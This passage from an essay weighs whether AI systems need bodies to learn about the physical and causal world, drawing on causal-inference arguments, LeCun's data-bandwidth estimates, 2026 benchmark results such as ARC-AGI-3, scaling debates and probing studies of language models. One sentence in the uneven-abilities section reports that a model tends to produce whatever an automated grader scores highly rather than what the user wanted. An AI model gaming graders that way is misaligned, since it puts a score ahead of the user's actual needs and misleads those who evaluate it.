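*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) cites a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem. Without further assumptions, data from observing a system cannot uniquely determine what causes what in it. Its example is a study in which countries that ate more chocolate per head had more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.791. National wealth probably explains both, so subsidizing chocolate would probably not produce more laureates. Supporters of embodiment can apply the theorem to AI by adding the premises that text and images are only observations and that a learner without a body cannot intervene. Together, these would imply that such a learner will confuse causes with correlations however large it grows.

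The premise about text is wrong, because people write down the results of experiments as well as what they happened to see. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. A learner could work out from many paired measurements that altitude affects temperature, or could read it in Wikipedia. They regard a model that learns this by reading as a parrot reciting causal knowledge, and suggest that learning from the measurements is closer to what people mean by understanding. But a report can be nearly as good as a trial for deciding between models A and B. Suppose ten reports each state that the fan ran when someone turned on the lamp, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of misreporting the result. Each report multiplies the odds on B by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5) instead of the 2 from a trial, so ten bring the odds to about 357 to 1. Ten websites that copied the same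 report would count as one, and a false report that everyone copied would mislead people and models alike.

Passive data can also include experiments. A video of someone switching on the lamp shows an intervention, and a viewer who can tell when the person, rather than the coin, controls the lamp learns as much as the person does. But the viewer can't choose the next experiment, so the argument should predict trouble with systems that nobody has experimented on yet, such as a newly built machine or a company's own software.

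If the system is digital, a software agent can run the experiments itself, which answers the other premise. *ACED-Bench* (2026) lists two test environments, PhysGym and NewtonBench, in which agents probe a simulated world to work out its physical laws. But it also cites a study in which agents behaved much the same when their feedback was scrambled, so an agent that can act may still not learn from the results.

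*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 6,727 simulated studies. The agent had a limited budget for observing a population or experimenting on it, and had to find which variables directly affected an outcome and by how much. The variables had random names, so nothing the model had read about them could help. In the simpler version, where every effect was linear, 94.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace to a cause came from the design of the experiments rather than from the conclusions the agents drew from them. A mid-range model found the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when given the same amount of poorly controlled data.

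Agents given 125 times the budget raised their success rate in the linear version from 17% to 78%, but mainly by testing more variables. They ran controlled experiments, which isolate a variable's direct effect, in only 15% of the studies with the largest budget and in none with smaller budgets.

This need not mean that bodies teach people how to experiment. A written five-step procedure got three of the models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, although their final results still trailed those of stronger models. People with a lifetime of bodily experience are also not always good experimenters. Psychologists study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that responds when certain objects are on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language-model agents reliably discover rules under which any one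 of the right objects is enough, but fail when the machine needs a combination. Human adults have a similar bias, while young children explore without it. Adults have far more bodily experience than young children, so a lack of it can't explain the adults' bias.

Choosing their own tests seems to help people. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares adults who chose which objects to try with adults who watched someone else's trials, and finds that active exploration substantially changes how adults perform. Language models didn't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, and they trailed the best human explorers on the combination rules. This is a weakness in how these models use interaction. To support the learning claim, however, defenders would need causal relations that nobody has reported, that only a body can probe, and that matter beyond physical tasks. The feel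 of a particular plastic hinge just before it snaps might qualify, if a model had to diagnose hinge failures in writing. But an engineer's measurements would often work as well, so the argument supports the cost claim more than the learning claim.

### Bandwidth

LeCun's bandwidth argument, which he posted in March 2024, compares how much data a language model and a young child take in. A large language model of that time learned from about 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments) of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries about ten bytes a second, so the eyes send the brain about 2 × 10⁷ bytes a second. Over the child's waking hours, that comes to a little over 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the model had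 read.

If bytes measured what a learner can learn, a model trained only on text should lack most of what a four-year-old knows about the world, and developers should be able to close the gap by adding enough video. The byte estimates are rough, since assuming one byte per optic nerve fibre per second would lower the ratio of the child's visual data to the model's text from about fifty to about six. The more serious problem is using bytes to measure what a learner can learn.

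An hour of uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 670 billion bytes, so the child's four years of seeing amount to as many bytes as about 1,700 hours, or 71 days, of such video. Ordinary compression reduces an hour of it to perhaps 2 billion bytes, about 300 times fewer, and most viewers would hardly notice. They could learn almost as much from the compressed version.

Information theory offers a better measure. Let *Q* be the unknown answer to some question and *D* the data. The entropy *H*(*Q*) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer beforehand, measured in bits, and *H*(*Q*|*D*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the data. The difference is what the data teach about the question:

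*I*(*Q*; *D*) = *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*Q*|*D*)

This can't be larger than the number of bits in *D*, so a byte count limits how much anyone can learn from *D* but doesn't show how much they will learn. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes, and learns next to nothing. From the 40-byte sentence "The mushrooms by the gate are poisonous.", a reader can learn something that years of looking at mushrooms might not teach. It is also not obvious that text is too small for models to learn from. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 × 10¹² bytes, a tenth of the text in LeCun's calculation, so it could not store all that text word for word, let alone the child's visual input.

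LeCun still has a point about particular questions. Few people have described how a badly stacked pile of pans slides off a shelf in enough detail for a reader to predict how the next pile will fall. For that question, *H*(*Q*|*D*) may stay high however much text developers add, which would set a minimum error. Video could lower that minimum, because it shows what people didn't think worth describing.

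But the calculation counts only data from the optic nerves, and a camera without limbs can collect what the eyes receive. If the argument succeeds, it favours vision-language models, and the video-trained world models that LeCun's company is building, over models trained only on text. It does not support the learning claim, because video recorded by other people is not bodily experience.

A better version would consider what the child chose to look at. A child who wonders what is under a cup can lift it and find out immediately, while a model trained on other people's videos can learn this only when a video shows someone lifting one. Active data can therefore have a much higher *I*(*Q*; *D*) per byte, which supports the cost claim for questions about physical objects. Ma and Narayanan similarly call the low bandwidth of digital environments a practical constraint rather than a theoretical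 one, and concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems because a consistent simulated world is hard to build.

### Evolution and unwritten skill

Moravec thought that human reasoning rests on much older abilities to perceive and move. Others make the same argument about language, which also evolved late. On this view, a system that learned from language alone would learn words but lack the abilities people use to interpret them.

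Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a recent version of this view in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He points out that mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet they build internal models of the physical world that work in new situations. Infants do something similar before they can talk, and this early understanding helps them learn language quickly. Tenenbaum therefore thinks the AI industry has the order backwards when it treats language as the source of thinking. If he is right, models built this way should be excellent at some hard tasks and poor at much easier ones. He reports that in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, but scored less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. That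 result is a year old, so it supports the argument only if newer models are still uneven in the same way.

Tenenbaum's remedy is software rather than a body. It relies on probabilistic programs, which represent uncertainty by making random choices, so that running one many times shows how likely each outcome is. In one project, Tenenbaum and colleagues gave people written descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and asked which colour would mostly fall off if something bumped it. A language model translated each description into a program that simulated the scene, and the researchers ran the simulations and averaged the results. The averages matched people's judgements almost as well as an earlier system that worked from images. The project used no robot, and the physical knowledge came from a simulator that people had written. If this approach works in general, it counts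 against the learning claim.

Tenenbaum also holds that the capacity to model the world is there from the start and doesn't simply emerge from experience. If so, a mouse gets that capacity from natural selection acting on its ancestors, all of which had bodies, rather than from its own bodily experience. Engineers who understood the capacity well enough could build it into a machine that had never moved.

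Engineers also may not need to build abilities in the order they evolved, which depended on what helped animals survive and on which earlier structures were available to modify. Written arithmetic is more recent than speech, yet computers could do it decades before they could hold a conversation. An ability also doesn't necessarily depend on the ones that came before it. Language may have come after vision because it needs vision, or because only animals that already lived in complicated groups had much use for it. The direct test is whether the later ability can exist without the earlier one, which is why people born without sight or movement matter so much to this dispute.

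Child development raises a similar problem. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. But language models did learn to write fluent English from text, with no live partner, so machines can at least learn the language itself in a way that children don't seem able to, though they need far more data. Fellous and colleagues contrast infants, who learn language efficiently from limited input through several senses, with AI systems that require vast quantities of text. This is good evidence for a version of the claim that learning without a body is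 less efficient, although it doesn't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of having parents who talk to the child.

Even unlimited text may not be enough for a model to learn some skills. A baker can tell by touch that dough needs more water and may be unable to explain how. Fellous and colleagues suggest that researchers studying embodied systems may need a "praxicon", an abstract representation of movements and the accompanying sensations, as well as a lexicon of symbols. The argument from unwritten skill predicts that models will do worst at skills that many people have but few have described.

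However, a skill that nobody has written about may still leave a record. A camera above the baker's bench would show how wet dough sags and sticks, and a model might learn from the pictures what the baker couldn't put into words. If only the fingers can detect the evidence, somebody has to measure forces, perhaps with sensors in the baker's glove. Those measurements would count as bodily experience, even though the body is the baker's. A model would probably need them to knead dough, so unwritten skill supports the control claim fairly well.

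Evidence for the learning claim would have to show that the missing knowledge affects something other than kneading. Researchers could ask a model that has only read about bread to diagnose collapsed loaves from customers' written descriptions, and compare its diagnoses with those of experienced bakers who see the same descriptions. If the bakers did better, and more text and video failed to close the gap, their years of handling dough would be a plausible explanation.

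## How far models without a body have come

AI progress can count against the learning claim, but only for one ability at a time. If a model with no bodily experience can do something, a learner doesn't need a body to learn it. Failures are weaker evidence, because developers may fix them next year with more data, memory or training. Anyone who argues that models still can't do something also has to check the newest ones, because in 2026 the answer sometimes changed within months.

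The record is also skewed towards abilities that are easy to score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about a test discussed below, argues that current models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Proofs and computer programs meet both conditions. Models can't get exact feedback on whether a grieving friend wants advice, so fast progress in mathematics is not much evidence about how well they can judge that.

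Describing these models as "without a body" assumes that none of their training data came from robots. Companies don't publish complete lists of that data, which could include some robot recordings. The share is probably small, but outsiders can't confirm that it is zero.

### Mathematics, software and exams

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that every network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut has a set of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) mentioned on 21 November a proof that came via Anthropic's Claude and was written for the proof-checking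 program Lean, but left discussion of it to the following week. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of math problems that runs up to research level.

These results are evidence against the idea that every mathematician must build abstract concepts from their own bodily experience, for instance by thinking of a set as a container. If that were true, a model without a body should get stuck well before research level. But the models learned the concepts from the mathematical literature, so their success shows only that a learner can do without the bodily experience. People may still have needed bodies to invent the concepts.

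Long software tasks test something closer to action, because the agent has to pursue a goal for days and correct its own mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Agents are less reliable at operating ordinary computer programs through the screen. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

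Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The paper that introduced it in early 2025 gave a best score of 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam covers plenty of physical subject matter, but only what experts can put in writing, so it can't show whether a model lacks knowledge that experts have but can't express.

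### Exploring an unfamiliar world

ARC-AGI-3 matters more to this dispute than the other tests because the player has to learn by acting. It is a collection of small computer games designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words or familiar pictures, and they require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

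The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for models that do better than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Testers stop a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more than early ones.

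The designers state that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people could solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. A typical person might not be able to solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

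| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

By late November, ARC Prize also listed 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, the software discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model relies on short notes it has written, and in long games it also loses its earliest moves. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. When OpenAI made this change for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*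 objected to comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%, since the two scores come from different setups. The objection is fair, but the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is still very large.

For the question about bodies, the adapted score seems more relevant. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and letting a model do the same adds no sensing or movement. Giving a model this memory also differs from writing game strategies into the software. One setup of that kind, which its builders designed around a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

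ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself compact notes in an improvised algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could solve the games. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the software sent the models each grid as text, not as a picture.

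An earlier section proposed testing the learning claim by having a model work out what causes what in an unfamiliar system. GPT-6 Astra passed a version of that test in the ARC-AGI-3 games. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that agents rarely run controlled experiments, because they tested different models on a different kind of task. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so pressing a key once in a given situation shows what it does there. In Liu and colleagues' simulated populations, an agent had to separate an effect from other influences.

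The games also leave out most of what makes a body hard to control. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so nothing moves until the player acts. A model can therefore think for an hour before each move, unlike a robot. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

The number of actions also covers only the experience a player needs after the game starts, not what the model learned in training, so it is little help in estimating the quantities the cost claim compares. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 test games cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

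The games may also not be unfamiliar to a model, since its developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train on them. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own number code for colours, though it had not been given the code. The designers responded by making the private games quite different from the public ones. That makes memorisation unlikely, but the scores don't indicate how much practice a model has had with games of this general kind.

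### LeCun's table

Several people have predicted limits that models without bodies would never pass. The best known prediction is LeCun's, from the January 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, it is obvious that the object will move too. But he believed that no text in the world explained this, so even an extremely powerful model trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn it.

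A chatbot asked this question today will reply that the object moves with the table, and will probably add that it may slide or tip over if the push is sudden. That answer alone is weak evidence, because the transcript of the 2022 interview is on the web and explains what happens to the object, so later models may have been trained on it.

A better test varies the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gave a later version of GPT-3, a text model, questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's failures, including one that begins with two trophies on a table. It also included similar new questions in case OpenAI had added the originals by hand. The newer model could answer questions that GPT-2 had got wrong. Critics then found harder questions. In 2024, Freethink reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, both failed a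 puzzle about how many vegetables would realistically remain on top of a plate.

The failure of LeCun's prediction refutes the specific claim that text can't teach a model about objects on tables. The general claim that text leaves out some everyday physical knowledge could still be true, since LeCun may have picked a bad example, but we should be less confident in it. Suppose someone gives the general claim a 50% probability and thinks an example chosen by an expert would fail 10% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. After seeing the example fail, they should lower their probability to about 11%. If they think experts are bad at choosing examples, and that 40% would fail even if the general claim were true, the probability should drop only to about 33%.

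LeCun's prediction was about learning from text, not about lacking a body. In the same interview he said that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, because they can hardly act in it, and that training on video could give machines some physical common sense. Even if every text model had failed the table question, a model trained on video might have answered it.

LeCun's argument about quantities of data has also changed. In the 2024 version, a child had taken in about fifty times as much data as a language model. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports a newer version in which a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. If the amounts are about equal, the argument has to depend on the kind of data vision provides.

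LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning predicted more broadly in a 2022 essay that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it trains. This prediction doesn't name an ability, so no single success could refute it. The table example was wrong, but it was a much more useful prediction because it could be tested.

### Whether scale explains the progress

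Many people who expect models without bodies to reach general intelligence rely on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data with more computing power become more capable. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one.

The weak version concerns only the model's prediction error on data it has not seen, which for a language model is its next-word penalty. It holds that this error *L* falls smoothly as computing *C* increases, according to a power law:

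*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*k*)

Here *a* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Early measurements of *k* across several kinds of task ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*k*) times as much computing, which is about 7 times if *k* is 0.35 and about 1,000 times if *k* is 0.1. In the formula, enough computing brings the error as close to zero as one likes. If the measured error stopped falling as developers added computing, the weak version would be false.

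The strong version is that new abilities appear as prediction error falls. Its supporters reason that a model can't keep improving its predictions by memorising, and eventually has to represent whatever produced the text. For example, working out who committed the crime helps a model predict the last line of a detective story. Only the strong version is relevant to the dispute about bodies, because a lower prediction error matters little unless it brings new abilities.

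Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong version, as its supporters usually state it, isn't falsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters often treat unpredictability as part of what makes an ability "emergent", and if a model lacks some ability, they can always reply that it will appear at a larger scale. The learning claim, as noted earlier, has the same problem in reverse. Both claims become testable once their supporters specify abilities, scores and amounts of computing in advance, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering such predictions before running experiments.

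They also note that a sudden jump in ability may come from how researchers measure it. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. ARC-AGI-3's scoring has a similar effect, because it squares the model's efficiency and gives nothing for a level the model doesn't finish within its limit. Part of the leap between March and September may therefore reflect a steadier improvement in ability. But ARC Prize also found that models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people, so some of the jump is probably real.

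The results of 2026 are not a clean success for scaling text prediction. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, models that have only learned to predict still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest test in the series. Scores rose when developers got models to reason at length before answering. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a best score of 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3 and a smaller relative. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on the same test. Developers had meanwhile given models a great deal of practice on problems with checkable answers. Since that practice produces active data, the record gives some support to the view that interaction matters, but much less to the view that the interaction has to involve a body.

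### Uneven abilities

The most serious objection to seeing these models' record as steady progress towards general intelligence is that their abilities aren't related to one another as a person's are. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this objection in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). In people, skill at one kind of problem usually predicts skill at similar ones, but AI systems can do advanced mathematics and still fail a primary-school problem.

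Mitchell cites a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but a solver who subtracts them gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details. Mitchell adds that good test scores can mislead, because the questions may have been in the training data or the model may be using a shortcut. For example, one network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant partly from the presence of a ruler.

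Mitchell connects the unevenness to how these systems learn. People have bodies, are curious, constantly intervene in the world and care about what happens as a result, whereas a language model learns by predicting text. This explanation may be right, but the kiwi problem is weak support for it, because handling fruit seems unlikely to teach someone whether to subtract the small ones. A more likely cause is that most school problems require using every number given. Children make the same kind of mistake despite having bodies. Around 1980, French researchers found that many schoolchildren who were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats gave the captain's age as 36.

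The kiwi results date from 2025, and Mitchell's essay came out before any of the models now at the top of ARC Prize's leaderboard. Until someone repeats the test on those models, the results are evidence only about older ones. Some current models do still perform unevenly. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are puzzles with fixed examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore. The strongest models score above 90% on all three in their best setups, so developers have closed this gap in some models without giving them bodies.

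The strongest models are uneven in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It is also good at producing whatever an automated grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models are unreliable, called GPT-6 Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considered the key question to be how robustly it can model unfamiliar games, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

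Marcus also expected the model to do best where answers can be checked, which matches the ARC-AGI-3 paper's account of where models succeed. On that account, developers can train models well only where a program can check the answer, so models should do well on physics problems with definite answers and fail at guessing a user's wishes. Mitchell's account, that models are uneven because they lack bodies, instead predicts particular trouble with questions about the physical world, even when the answers are easy to check. GPT-6.2 Astra's difficulty with users' intentions fits the ARC-AGI-3 paper's account better, although Mitchell could reply that understanding what other people want also comes from living among them.

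## Testing what language and images teach about the physical world

The games of ARC-AGI-3 contain no weight, friction or distance, so a model could master them without learning much about how objects in a kitchen behave. Researchers can test what a model without a body has learned about the physical world by comparing its concepts with people's, looking for physical information inside the network, and giving it problems to solve from pictures and video. With each method, a model can do badly for reasons other than its lack of a body, or do well by using a shortcut.

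### Comparing the model's concepts with people's

Psychologists have asked volunteers to rate thousands of words. For example, volunteers rated how much they experience a lemon by tasting, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly), and the average rating was 4.45. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and check whether its ratings agree with people's.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the words rather than the exact ratings. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* words with no ties,

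*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people order four words by taste as lemon, soup, ladder, justice, and a model swaps lemon and soup. Two words are then one rank out, Σ*d*² is 2, and *ρ* is 0.8.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, do not directly concern sensing or moving, and those ratings came from 829 people. For the other 11 features, another 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each word through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained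 on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times. When asked about senses or movement, the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. The researchers also compared the models with individual raters, and counted a model as matching people on a feature if its agreement with the raters was not detectably lower than the raters' agreement with one another.

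| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about sensing or moving (7 features) | Level with people in 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Senses (6 features) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement (5 features) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models match people's ratings less well on sensory features than on abstract ones, and least well on movement. Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the senses or movement. On touch, sight and the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another. A model without a body can therefore judge how much the hands matter to thousands of concepts about as well as a typical rater.

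That standard is lenient, though. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus some personal noise. If two people's ratings correlate at *r*, a perfect copy of the shared opinion would correlate with each person's ratings at about √*r*. If *r* is 0.36, the perfect copy would reach 0.6. A model at 0.4 would then count as level with people despite falling well short of the shared opinion, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

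Xu and colleagues also asked whether models arrange words as people do when several features are considered together. People place pasta nearer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both smell strongly. Compared with their match on abstract features, OpenAI's models matched people only slightly worse on the senses (by 0.13 standard deviations) but far worse on movement (by 1.87). Google's models did much worse on both, with no reliable difference between the two. In this analysis, the finding that movement is hardest therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

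Learning from images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on features that people associate with vision, such as how easy a word is to picture. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement across features, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM 2. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, but it is not obvious why greater size alone would help most with visual features.

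*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the same kind of test, but the three that accept images did no better on the visual feature than the other five. Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model, rated "lemon" 0.01 for taste, while GPT-4o rated it 4.49. Gemma's training text must have mentioned many times that lemons are sour, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the rating task rather than ignorance of lemons.

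Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested how much training on human ratings could narrow the gap between a model and people. GPT-4o-mini's arrangement of English words by sensory and motor features initially correlated with people's at only 0.19, and the training raised this to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58, a gain that memorising English ratings can't explain. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match with people on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model evidently had relevant knowledge that its original answers did not show. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the result depends on the training task.

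The gap that Xu and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence for the learning claim. They collected their models' answers in 2023 or soon after, and a later check on DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave results similar to GPT-4's. They suggest that the models do poorly on movement-related features either because people rarely describe movements in writing or because people learn these features by moving. Only the second explanation would support the learning claim. Either way, the ratings measure what people report about words. A model could correctly rate "hammer" as something people experience with their hands and still fail to identify which end of a hammer is heavier.

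### Looking inside the network

Researchers can avoid some of the trouble with rating scales by reading information from the network directly. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to predict some fact about the word from those numbers:

prediction = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x* values are the activations. The researcher chooses *b* and the weights *w* to minimize error on some examples, usually with a penalty on large weights to discourage fitting noise, and then tests the formula on other examples. The formula is deliberately simple because a complicated probe could compute the answer itself, and its success would reveal little about the model.

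Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places into Llama 2, a family of text models, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 matches always guessing the average position. A more complicated probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.93. The same method scored 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died but only 0.36 on places within New York City, probably because few people write about most of those places.

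A high score could be misleading, because the network might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn from its examples where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries when fitting the probe. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but not in exactly the right place, a limitation it shared with the map of villages drawn from distances alone.

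A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used its information about dates, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one neuron that tracked them. This changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. The results show that a network can learn roughly where things are from text alone, but not that it learns what happens when things move. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that such a map is not a causal model of the world.

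The classic experiment on learning rules of change used the board game Othello, in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full test set was 0.02%.

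They then used probes on the network's activations to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong on 1.7%, against about 26% on the untrained network. In the most important test, the researchers altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves suited the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if it had ignored the change. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

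The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes work if they are trained to tell whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black either if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, and no weighted sum can compute an either-or combination of that kind. A probe may therefore fail even when the model has the information, because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form.

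#### The objection that the network learned rules of thumb

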